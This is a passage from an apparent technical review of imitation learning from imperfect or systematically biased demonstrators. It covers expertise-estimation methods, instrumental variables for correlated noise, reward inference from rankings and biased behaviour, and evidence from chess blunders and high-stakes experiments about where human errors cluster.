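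Uniform randomness also describes habits poorly. If five operators always take one action in some situation and a sixth always takes another, ILEED can fit the recordings by giving the sixth operator no expertise or by treating both actions as part of the good policy. With ten possible actions, the first fits better, and the sixth operator's demonstrations get no weight. With twenty, the second fits better, with the policy taking each action as often as it was recorded, because random choices among twenty actions would rarely land on the same one every time. Neither fit depends on which operator is right. If only the sixth operator holds on to the nut until it is fully down, ILEED may discard the only correct demonstrations.

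### Telling the demonstrators apart

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, combine the two earlier ideas. Like ILEED, their method (LEOS-IL) gives each demonstrator an unknown expertise level. Like the 2020 method, it allows the bad behaviour to be systematic. For demonstrator i, the frequency of a given pair of situation and action is

α_i × good(s, a) + (1 − α_i) × bad(s, a)

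where good(s, a) and bad(s, a) are the pair's frequencies under the two behaviours. All the demonstrators share the same good behaviour and the same bad one, and differ only in how they mix them.

The data record who produced each pair, but not whether the pair is good or bad. LEOS-IL therefore trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the pair. If A acts well 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, a pair that looks like A's work is probably good. Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, had already shown how to convert a prediction of an example's source into a prediction of its class. One of their examples is patient data from areas with different rates of a disease, where the rates are public but the individual diagnoses are not.

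Let x be the score of a pair, meaning the probability that it came from the good behaviour if both behaviours were equally common. When A and B contribute equal amounts of data, the probability that A recorded the pair is

P(A) = [α_A x + (1 − α_A)(1 − x)] / [α_A x + (1 − α_A)(1 − x) + α_B x + (1 − α_B)(1 − x)]

With expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula reduces to 0.1 + 0.8x. If the classifier gives A a probability of 0.74, the score x is 0.8. LEOS-IL builds the formula into the network, which outputs x and is trained on whether the resulting guess about the demonstrator is correct.

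The conversion needs the expertise levels, which Lu and colleagues took as given. Pan, Lu and colleagues estimate them by alternating between training the scores and updating the levels. They start with random levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and train the scores as if those levels were correct. Then they count a pair as good if its score exceeds 0.5, and set each person's level to the share of their pairs that are good. Retraining with the new levels improves the scores, which in turn improves the next estimate of the levels.

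This can go wrong because the system learns from its own labels. Sometimes all the estimated levels collapse to nearly the same value, and the researchers restart from new random levels. Once the estimates settle, an expert looks at five pairs and says whether each is good. If most of the answers contradict the system's labels, the researchers swap "good" and "bad" throughout.

In the last stage, the imitator practises in simulation and earns more reward for actions with higher scores. The system keeps updating the scores during practice by treating the imitator's behaviour as bad, which is mostly true early on, and repeatedly relabelling the highest-scoring demonstrations as good. It stops relabelling once the labels have settled, because a competent imitator's actions start to look like good demonstrations. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, removing this stopping rule cut the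 imitator's score from 6,085 to 2,130.

### Wide and narrow differences in skill

The method was tested on simulated robots. A fully trained policy provided the good behaviour, and an early version of it provided the bad behaviour. Each of six demonstrators contributed 5,000 pairs. Their expertise levels were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one.

| Result | Expertise 0.1 to 0.9 | Expertise 0.05 to 0.15 |
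|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated expertise, by robot | 0.00002 to 0.004 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Pairs labelled good that really were, before practice | 99.9% or more | 43% to 79% |
| The same, after practice | 99.9% or more | 88% to 99.9% |
| Four-legged robot: LEOS-IL's score | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Four-legged robot: best other method using all the data | 1,744 | 1,473 |
| Four-legged robot: imitator trained only on the good pairs | 5,660 | 5,542 |

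On a two-legged walking robot, the method estimated skill levels from 0.18 to 0.29 for six demonstrators whose true levels ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. An error of 0.13 is large when the true levels average 0.1, but the method still ranked all six correctly. It mislabelled about 15% of the bad pairs as good, which raised every estimate by a similar amount.

The conversion formula helps explain why the harder test produces this error. If two demonstrators have levels of 0.15 and 0.05, a pair that is certainly bad has a 47% probability of coming from the better demonstrator, and a pair at the cut-off for being labelled good has a 50% probability. The classifier therefore has to detect a difference of three percentage points. With levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities are 10% and 50%, a difference of 40 points.

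Practice then corrected most of the wrong labels, so even the harder test produced good policies. But the researchers set the share of demonstrations to relabel as good to the true share, which a developer would not normally know. In the harder test, this was 10%. When they used 20% instead, the four-legged robot's score fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting the share too low did much less harm, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

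The simulated data also match the method's assumption exactly because every demonstrator's bad actions came from the same bad policy. Among real operators, one may tilt the nut, another may rush, and a third may grip it too loosely. Pan, Lu and colleagues did not test the method on human demonstrations. ILEED scored 1,428 on the four-legged robot in their easier test, but the comparison is uneven because ILEED learns only from the recordings and never practises.

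### What the recordings leave open

Suppose operator A places the nut straight 80% of the time and operator B does so 30% of the time, and both tilt it the rest of the time. At least three explanations fit these frequencies exactly.

| Explanation | Good behaviour goes straight | Bad behaviour goes straight | A's expertise | B's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight is good | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
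| Tilting is good | 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Both behaviours vary | 90% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

More demonstrations would not help to choose between these explanations. LEOS-IL excludes the last one by assuming that the data contain some pairs that only the good behaviour produces and some that only the bad one does. Two explanations remain. Replacing every expertise level α with 1 − α and exchanging the two behaviours turns one explanation into the other without changing the predicted data, so the system needs at least one answer from outside to choose between them.

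One answer can be enough if the labels are otherwise accurate. In tests on the four-legged robot, one expert answer worked about as well as five. In the harder test, however, 14% of the walking robot's labels were wrong before practice. A single answer about a random pair would therefore give the wrong orientation 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority of five. Asking for five answers is worth the small extra effort.

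The 2020 method assumes that most of the data are good, and ILEED assumes that bad actions are scattered. Both use these assumptions in place of an outside judgment of which demonstrations are good, and both fail when most demonstrators make the same mistake.

If A and B each go straight 70% of the time, a straight approach is equally likely to have come from either of them, and so is a tilted one. The classifier can only guess, and the formula gives P(A) = 0.5 whatever the score is. Lu and colleagues therefore require at least two groups with different shares of good examples. Small differences can also cause problems, because LEOS-IL restarts whenever the variance of its estimated levels falls below 0.0005. Six demonstrators with levels spaced evenly from 0.08 to 0.12 have a variance of about 0.0002, so LEOS-IL would restart even if it had estimated their levels correctly.

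For the same reason, a method that learns only from differences between demonstrators cannot detect an error that they all make equally often, even if they differ in other ways. If the operators who go straight 80% and 30% of the time both open the gripper too early in 60% of their attempts, the timing of the release gives no information about who was steering. On its own, an early release therefore gets a score of exactly 0.5, as does a correct one. The method can learn that A is better at approaching the rod, but it learns nothing about when to let go. Asking the expert whether a straight approach is good does not change this.

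The method would reward an error as a sign of skill if the better operators make it more often. For example, if A, the better operator, skips a grip check in 50% of attempts and B skips it in 25%, skipping the check gets a score of about 0.86.

### Weighting by results

Some recent methods estimate how much each demonstration helps the trained policy, without having to define skill. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example reduces the policy's error on a small set of validation demonstrations chosen to represent the desired behaviour. It then keeps the demonstrations with the highest total scores. Compared with methods that judge demonstrations by features of their situations and actions, it raised success rates by up to 23.2% on robomimic tasks and 30.0% on a real robot. The method relies on the validation set as its outside standard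 of good behaviour, so if the same six operators recorded that set with the same early releases, demonstrations with early releases will score well.

*CUPID* (2025), which applies influence functions to robomimic tasks including Square, found that the demonstrations people rate highest do not always produce the most successful policy. Quality measures helped when poor demonstrations were the main problem, but hurt in a box-tucking task, where the better-looking demonstrations taught a strategy that failed in testing. A developer who has estimated the operators' skill should therefore still compare a policy trained with those weights to an unweighted one on the task itself.

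### When people choose what to demonstrate

Weighting can also arise without anyone planning it. People who choose what to record or write about often choose what they know, so the data on each topic come mostly from those who understand it. Even a learner that copies the data exactly can then outperform every contributor across all topics combined.

Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for this with two demonstrators, a and b. Let R_a(s) be the expected reward of a's action in situation s, and let g(a | s) be the share of the recordings of that situation that came from a. An exact copy can beat both demonstrators only if

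average over s of [R_a(s) − R_b(s)] × [g(a | s) − g(b | s)] > 0

The product is positive when the better demonstrator supplied more of the data. This condition is a kind of covariance between skill and amount of data.

Suppose that demonstrator A grasps the nut correctly 90% of the time but places it correctly only 50% of the time, and demonstrator B has the opposite strengths. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If they record equal amounts of both steps, a policy that copies their recordings exactly is also right 70% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the recordings of the step they do well, the policy is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, without any estimate of skill or change of temperature.

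The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If A were right 90% of the time on the first step and 80% on the second, and B were right 50% and 85% of the time, the same division of the recordings would satisfy it. But the copy would be right 83% of the time, below A's average of 85%.

To test the idea, the researchers returned to their invented facts and divided them into 5,000 topics. Each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in certain topics. An expert who was right about a share r of a topic wrote down a fact from it with probability

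c × r + (1 − c)

where c sets how closely people keep to what they know. At c = 1, an expert who knows nothing about a topic never writes about it. At c = 0.8, the lowest value tested, such an expert still includes 20% of the facts that come up. With enough experts, the trained language model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as c increased.

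Abreu and colleagues present this as a way to outperform one's sources when non-experts share misconceptions. But the wrong facts in the simulation were again random substitutions, so some of the gain may have come from scattered mistakes cancelling out. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about cases where the non-experts all believe the same wrong thing.

It also did not include people who demonstrate most where they are wrong. If A and B each supply 80% of the recordings of the step they do badly, the average product is negative and, as the condition predicts, the copy does worse than either of them, getting only 58% right. Something similar can happen without overconfidence, as when the slower, inexperienced pair supplied most of the training examples on Square.

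A minority who are confidently wrong can also outweigh a correct majority if they record more demonstrations. Suppose seven of ten people handle a situation correctly and record it once each, while the other three all make the same mistake and record it five times each. The data then contain 15 wrong demonstrations and seven right ones. An imitator that matches the frequencies in the data makes the mistake 68% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely action makes it every time.

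In that situation, giving each person the same total weight restores the majority of seven to three. But if the three frequent contributors were specialists and the other seven were mistaken, equal weighting would put the right answer in the minority. How much people record shows how willing they are to demonstrate, and a developer has to check their actions against an independent standard before treating frequent contributors as more skilled.

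## Correcting an error that all demonstrators share

Correcting a mistake that every demonstrator makes equally often requires information from outside the demonstrations, because neither averaging nor weighting them can remove it. Methods differ mainly in where they get that information and what they must assume to use it.

### Why the demonstrations cannot settle it

In the plug example, recordings that average 56 newtons are equally consistent with a correct force of 56 and with a correct force of 50 plus a shared error of 6. Some methods that remove hidden disturbances from demonstrations build this limit into their assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat each recorded action as the expert's intended action plus noise that averages zero. They say this loses no generality,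 because any constant error can count as part of the expert's policy. Their method therefore learns any such error as part of the policy.

Watching how people respond to results may not help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analysed a user who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results and misperceives some of them in a fixed way. If the user fails to notice one success in five, an option that works 60% of the time seems to work 48% of the time. The user then makes each choice with the same probability as an accurate user whose option really works 48% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of these two users is making them.

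The researchers then let the observer intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An accurate user gives up the option, but a user with confirmation bias who is already confident in it discounts the failures and keeps choosing it, so enough forced failures will distinguish the two. Forced failures can't reveal the bias of the user who misses one success in five, because that user sees every failure correctly. An intervention helps only if people with the error respond to it differently from people without it.

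### Disturbances that fade with time

One kind of shared error is correlated over time. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who demonstrates how to fly a drone straight in a persistent wind. The recorded movements combine the pilot's steering with the push of the wind, and the same wind has already affected the drone's position.

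A simplified version shows the effect. Let s_t be the drone's distance to the right of its line at step t. The pilot always steers to cancel the whole deviation, and the wind adds a push w_t, which averages zero:

recorded movement: a_t = −s_t + w_t

next position: s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t = w_t

The pilot's rule has a slope of −1, meaning one metre of correction for each metre of deviation. Suppose that pushes one step apart have a correlation of 0.3 and pushes further apart are unrelated. The present position equals the previous push, so a least-squares imitator learns the slope

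covariance(a_t, s_t) / variance(s_t) = −1 + 0.3 = −0.7

When the drone is to the right of the line, the wind that pushed it there is often still blowing, so the recorded movement back is smaller than the pilot intended. The imitator learns to correct only 70% of each deviation, and in the same wind it would typically stray about 14% further from the line than the pilot did. Recordings from every pilot who flies in this wind have the same shortfall, so adding pilots does not correct it.

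Economists handle this kind of problem with an *instrumental variable*, which here is the position one step earlier, s_{t−1}. The earlier position is related to the present position but not to the present push, and it affects the present movement only through the present position. Dividing its covariance with the movement by its covariance with the present position gives −0.3/0.3 = −1, which is the pilot's actual rule. This estimate is less precise than one from ordinary regression because the earlier position predicts the present one only weakly. In this example, reaching the same precision takes more than ten times as much data.

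Swamy and colleagues built two versions of this idea for neural networks. DoubIL clones the expert in the ordinary way, then runs the imitator in a simulator to produce a new next situation from each recorded one. It trains a second policy on the new situations paired with the recorded actions. The noise in the new situations is fresh, so it is unrelated to the noise in the actions. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from earlier situations, and adjusts the policy until those errors are no longer predictable.

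The researchers tested both methods on a lunar-lander game and two simulated running robots. The experts were trained programs, and the noise in each action carried over to the next. Both methods came closer than behaviour cloning to the experts' intended actions. On the two robots, both methods nearly matched the experts' performance when given enough data.

A developer can also compare a policy trained by behaviour cloning with one trained by an instrumental method. In theory, the two differ in each situation by the average disturbance there. With enough data, a large difference shows where a lasting disturbance has distorted the recordings.

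The choice of instrument depends on how long the disturbance lasts. If pushes two steps apart also have a correlation of 0.1, the previous position gives a slope of (−0.3 + 0.1)/0.3, or about −0.67, which is slightly worse than ordinary regression. The position two steps earlier gives −1 again. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, therefore test earlier situations one by one. For each candidate, they fit a policy and check whether the remaining errors are statistically independent of that candidate. With unlimited data, a valid instrument always passes, but an invalid one fails only under further assumptions. In a linear system where all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes.

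Shao and colleagues also allow for things that the expert knew but the recording omitted, such as seasonal demand when an airline sets its ticket prices. Their method, DML-IL, uses the earlier history both as an instrument and to help infer what the expert knew. After training on 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, it did better than the other methods in a simulated pricing task and on three simulated robots. Behaviour cloning earned little more than a random policy in the pricing task. DML-IL did worse the longer the disturbance lasted, and when it lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, the method did about as well as ResiduIL. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on how long the disturbance lasts, and generally cannot confirm that limit from the data.

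All these methods are designed to recover what the demonstrators intended, and a shared mistake can be part of that intention. If every pilot habitually corrects only 70% of a deviation in still air, an instrumental method will learn a slope of −0.7. If every pilot believes that the line is two metres to the right of its true position, the recorded movement is −s_t + 2 + w_t, and the method will learn the extra 2. A steady wind that pushes the drone two metres to the right at every step produces the same equation, so the method cannot distinguish the pilots' error from the wind. A fault that lasts for the whole demonstration, such as an oversensitive joystick, affects every earlier step as well.

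### Information about outcomes

Developers can use the results of attempts to find a mistake that the demonstrators do not know they are making. Suppose operators release the nut early in 60% of attempts and succeed in 70% of those, compared with 95% when they hold on. Discarding the failures would not correct the mistake. Out of every 100 attempts, 42 are successful early releases and 38 are successful late ones, so early releases still make up 52.5% of the remaining data. An imitator that takes the most likely action will still release early every time. The developer has to keep the failures to compare the success rates of the two actions and see which is better.

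T-REX, a method that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares whole demonstrations. Someone ranks them from worst to best, and a network learns a reward that is higher in total for the better ones. If R_i and R_j are the predicted totals for demonstrations i and j, the predicted probability that j is better is

exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

Training raises this probability for each pair in which j has the higher rank. The imitator then practises to earn the learned reward. Because it does not copy actions directly, it can outperform the best demonstration if a higher learned reward still means better performance beyond the range of the demonstrations.

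In the plug example, suppose that pressing with 52 newtons gave a better connection than pressing with either 60 or 45. If quality falls off equally on both sides of the correct force, that force must be below 56 newtons, the midpoint of 52 and 60, and above 48.5, the midpoint of 45 and 52. The group's average of 56 is therefore too high, although nobody has measured the correct force directly. These comparisons were possible only because people pressed with different forces, so the random errors that averaging removes can help reveal an error that everyone shares.

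D-REX, a successor from the same year, needs no human ranking. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy and ranks the attempts by assuming that noisier ones are worse. That assumption is often true, but the ranking cannot reveal a constant offset. Adding noise to a press of 56 newtons makes the average result worse whether the correct force is 50 or 56, so the ranking is the same in both cases.

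Robots can also learn from their own successes and failures. In RECAP, a 2025 method from the company Physical Intelligence, one network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled by whether it did better than expected. When the robot runs, the policy receives the "good" label. A robot that occasionally holds on to the nut for longer could learn that late releases work better, even if most of its demonstrators let go early.

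Measured outcomes can reveal a shared error only if the error affects them. If skipping a grip check causes one extra drop in 200 attempts, 1,000 attempts will contain about five extra drops, which are easy to miss among the other failures. Human rankings can repeat the demonstrators' error if the rankers share it.

### Modelling how people go wrong

A different approach is to infer what the demonstrators wanted and then pursue that goal better than they did. This requires a *planner*, a description of how a person's goals and biases lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. For example, the operators who release the nut early may want to place it securely but misjudge the moment, or they may want to drop it and do so competently.

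Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. Once someone has a complete description of a person's behaviour, three odd explanations require only a few more lines of code:

- The person has no goals and simply behaves this way.
- The person's only goal is to behave exactly this way.
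- The person wants to do anything except this, and always picks the worst option.

A realistic explanation would have to describe each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The researchers conclude that this explanation is probably longer than the odd explanations, so choosing the simplest one would rule it out.

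That last step is the weakest part of the argument, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Human behaviour comes from brains that may contain something like goals and biases, so the shortest description of the behaviour might include them. A realistic explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one that works. Similar reasoning would imply that physicists cannot find the laws of nature by preferring simple theories, which few people would accept.

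Another argument in the paper is harder to answer. Suppose the realistic explanation of someone's behaviour is that they want a secure placement and pursue it fairly well. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives a second explanation, in which they want an insecure placement and pursue it fairly badly. The second explanation is hardly any longer than the first, and both predict the same behaviour, much as swapping the labels "good" and "bad" made no difference to the fit in LEOS-IL.

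Armstrong and Mindermann say the task needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, adds that a simple assumption can be enough to single out a very complicated goal.

In some settings the assumptions can be fairly weak. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* considers yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a possible heart attack. It gives conditions under which an observer can work out exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if that person decides suboptimally. Uncertain cases make this easier because almost any doctor treats an obvious heart attack, so only the borderline cases show how much worse the doctor considers a missed heart attack than an unnecessary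 treatment.

A known bias can make people's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is. The observer must know that the person is optimistic, though, and it is unclear how much harm a wrong model of the person does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) derives a bound on the resulting error and reports encouraging results in simple grid worlds and a lunar-lander game. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) warns that the results can be arbitrarily bad if the assumed bias is wrong.

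Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from the data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's goals are known for some of the tasks, so a neural network can learn how those goals turn into actions. The second, which requires no known goals, is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network starts as an optimal planner and then adapts to the demonstrations.

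The demonstrators were programs that moved around small grids with rewards and penalties on some squares. Five had built-in biases. Two were impatient in different ways, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Five more had the same biases but chose their moves partly at random. The researchers inferred the rewards from each demonstrator's behaviour, planned the best route for those inferred rewards, and measured the share of the maximum true reward that the route earned. The table averages these scores over the five biases.

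| Method | Bias only | Bias and random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimal demonstrators | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes optimal demonstrators | 86.4% | 55.1% |
| Neural planner, assumes only random errors | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Neural planner, learns the bias from tasks with known goals | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Neural planner, learns the bias from a near-optimal start | 86.6% | 84.7% |

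When the demonstrators were biased but made no random choices, learning the bias was no better than ignoring it. An exact planner that ignored the bias did better than either method, because both relied on an inaccurate neural planner. Learning the bias from known goals helped when the demonstrators also chose partly at random. The researchers suggest that assuming demonstrators are optimal works well when they don't choose randomly, because a biased demonstrator may still end up at the best reward and so show where that reward is. A bias that led people to the wrong place would be harder to handle. The experiments involved no real people.

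The method had to start from the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal. Without that start, the average score across all the demonstrators fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Flexible learning alone did not separate goals from biases, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

A developer can more simply use tasks with known goals to calibrate the correction. If people press with 56 newtons on a plug that needs 50, and with 112 newtons on a second plug whose correct force is unknown, the second plug needs 106 newtons if people always press 6 newtons too hard, or 100 if they always press 12% too hard. Testing them on a third plug with a known and very different correct force would show which rule fits better.

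### Changing the demonstrations

It can be easier to remove the cause of an error and record new demonstrations. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for the MetaFine Open Competition, in which a simulated robot arm performs five precise tasks. The demonstrator, or teacher, was a scripted program that could read the exact position of every object from the simulator. The imitator, or student, received only a camera image, the arm's joint positions and a code for the instruction. It had no memory of earlier observations and carried out eight steps before receiving a new one.

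The teacher almost always succeeded, but some of its habits harmed the student. It sometimes paused for 13 to 25 steps to let the arm settle, and it kept track of when to move on. The student learned to pause without learning when to move on. When it stopped in such a position, it saw an image in which the teacher had held still, so it held still for eight steps, saw the same image and held still again. One version of the student failed all 240 attempts at inserting a letter-shaped peg, typically because it held the correctly placed peg until time ran out. The team removed the stalls by shortening the pauses to at most three steps and making the teacher release the peg as soon as it was in place.

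Another habit affected the task of pressing a switch. The teacher always began its push 4 cm above the switch, so the student learned to move 4 cm and not to look for the switch. When the student started 10 mm too high, it stopped about 11 mm short. The team then varied the starting height between 2.5 and 7 cm, which forced the student to use the image. Together with the shorter pauses, this raised the number of successes from 439 to 497 out of 500. (The new data set was also twice as large.)

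Inserting letters was the hardest task, and performance on it improved in several stages. Each stage after the first also added recordings in which the teacher took over from a struggling student.

| Main change in the demonstrations | Recorded attempts | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 1,541 | 13 |
| Includes off-centre grasps and recoveries from misalignment | 4,067 | 34 |
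| Shorter pauses and earlier release | 3,818 | 61 |
| Takeovers continue from the arm's current height | 5,358 | 71 |

The third version used the same network as the second and 6% less data, so the improvement came from the content of the demonstrations. The last change fixed a conflict that the team had introduced. When the teacher took over, it first raised the arm by 2 cm, but in ordinary demonstrations it moved the arm straight down. The student learned both motions and often hovered at the height where they balanced. Corrections can cause new errors if they conflict with the rest of the data.

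Zhang and colleagues came second in the competition, with an overall score of 0.947, compared with 0.430 for the organisers' baseline. However, they often made several changes at once, so the contribution of each is uncertain. Some changes that improved results in their own tests did not raise the official score.

A scripted teacher is easy to change, but human demonstrators have to unlearn a habit. A developer can help them by changing the instructions or the equipment, for instance by displaying the force as they press the plug. That helps only once someone has established that the correct force is 50 newtons. The MetaFine team got the equivalent information by testing the student, studying its failures and tracing each one back to the teacher by hand. This procedure would miss a shared error that never made the student fail a test.

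## Testing where errors cluster: novel and high-stakes situations

A test can reveal a shared error only if it includes the situations where the error occurs. When those situations are rare, an imitator can do well on average and still fail in nearly all of them.

### How an average hides the problem

Suppose that 99% of situations are ordinary, and that demonstrators make mistakes in 1% of them, independently of one another. In the remaining 1% of situations, they all make the same mistake 60% of the time. An imitator that copies them exactly is wrong in 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% of its decisions, or about 1.6%. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it avoids the independent mistakes but makes the shared mistake every time one of the rarer situations occurs.

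| | Exact copy | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ordinary situations | 1% | 0% |
| Error in rare situations | 60% | 100% |
| Error overall | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions, if a rare error costs 1,000 and a routine one costs 1 | 6,010 | 10,000 |

A test of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would probably lead a developer to prefer the second imitator, even though its expected harm is about two thirds higher. The developer would expect about 16 errors from the first imitator and 10 from the second, but all ten of the second imitator's errors would fall in the rare situations. The second imitator would still do more expected harm with a smaller gap between the two kinds of error, as long as a rare error is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a routine one.

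The comparison also depends on how often the rare situations occur where the imitator works. If they make up more than about 2.4% of decisions, the second imitator makes more errors overall as well, so the imitator that makes fewer errors in one hospital or factory may make more in another.

The 60% figure is invented. Whether real demonstrators behave like this depends on whether their mistakes concentrate in certain situations and whether they make the same mistake there. It also helps to distinguish a situation's novelty, difficulty and stakes. *Novelty* is how rarely the demonstrators have met situations like it, *difficulty* is how easy it is to choose wrongly, and *stakes* are how bad the consequences of a wrong choice would be. For an emergency doctor, an obvious heart attack has high stakes but is familiar and easy, while an unusual but harmless rash is novel and has low stakes.

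### Chess blunders against perfect play

The most detailed evidence on difficulty comes from chess. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, and a database called a tablebase lists each position's result under perfect play. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. This standard does not depend on players' opinions or a chess program's estimates.

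"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" analyzes 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server, many from games that gave each player three minutes, and 880,000 moves from tournaments between the world's strongest players. It leaves out positions that were already lost, because no move can make those worse.

Their main measure of difficulty is the *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has ten legal moves and only one keeps the win, its blunder potential is 0.9. A simple formula fits the error rates fairly well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, so that for a blunder potential β

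error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives the following rates.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8.3% |

Difficulty affected the error rate more than skill did. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than replacing a player rated 1800 with one rated 1200, although the higher-rated player would almost always beat the other. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Time pressure also had a smaller effect than difficulty, except in roughly the last ten seconds of a game.

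The researchers also trained a model to pick out the blunders in a set of amateur moves, half of which were blunders. Using only measures of difficulty, the model was right 75% of the time. Its accuracy was 55% with only the players' ratings and 53% with only the time remaining, and adding either to the measures of difficulty did not improve it. Ratings did help to predict who would blunder when everyone faced the same position, with an accuracy of 62%.

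In most positions, stronger players blundered less. But the researchers found several "skill-anomalous" positions, in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. These were among the most common positions, each recurring thousands of times, so it is unclear how frequent such positions are in general. In the researchers' examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so deliberate sacrifices for a later advantage do not explain the result. In skill-anomalous positions, giving more weight to demonstrators with a high overall rating would make an imitator worse.

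### Whether players make the same mistake

Demonstrators can err often without making the same error. In the position with one sound move and nine blunders, if amateurs follow the formula exactly, they play the sound move 62.5% of the time and each blunder about 4% of the time, so an imitator that picks the most likely action always plays the sound move. But the formula only describes averages, and in a particular position most of the mistakes may be the same tempting blunder.

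*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, the family of move-predicting networks that includes Maia-2, and also tested whether a network could tell from the board alone which positions lead to blunders. The researchers took positions that had occurred more than ten times in online games and asked whether more than 10% of the players who faced them had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting whether one particular player would blunder was harder, and accuracy from the board alone fell to 67.7%. Mistakes therefore cluster in positions that a developer could identify in advance, although a position could pass the 10% threshold even if most players did not blunder there.

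Other results suggest that players share some of their tendencies. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's choices with those of Leela, a much stronger program that did not learn from human games. Maia's moves showed a bias towards captures, checks and castling, which matches most of the human biases the researchers looked for, but no bias against moving pieces backwards. If Maia-2's predictions are accurate, a blunder is the most common choice among weak players in the positions that Jiao and colleagues selected.

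But many blunders are not shared across players. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that all the networks were less accurate at predicting worse moves, and suggests that poor moves are more random. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), networks adapted to a single player predicted that player's major mistakes better than a general network did, so some mistakes are personal habits. Chess players evidently make random, personal and shared errors, but none of these results gives the share of positions in which most players choose the same wrong move.

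The chess evidence is also of little use for judging how novelty affects error. Both studies of where blunders occur relied heavily on positions that recur often, because only those provide many decisions to compare.

### Stakes and familiarity

High stakes can make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005) had 87 residents of a rural Indian town play six games of skill, memory and problem-solving. The top payment for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest amount was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the top performance level in 25.6% of games in the lowest-paid group, 22.2% in the middle group and 6.3% in the highest-paid group.

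These games may have been unfamiliar to the players, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students practised two simple tasks, then did each one for up to $30 and for up to $300. With more money at stake, they got worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten and better at pressing two keys alternately. Novelty does not explain the decline, because adding was familiar and the students had practised. The researchers concluded that high stakes improve performance when a task needs only effort and can worsen it when the task needs thought. However, the second sample was small, and the effects in India varied from game to game.

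In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues studied mistakes that psychologists already knew to be systematic. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions with tempting wrong answers, first without a bonus and then with a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer. The larger bonus, which was more than the median student's monthly income, made students spend about 40% longer on each question, but in five of the six types of task it did not significantly reduce their mistakes.

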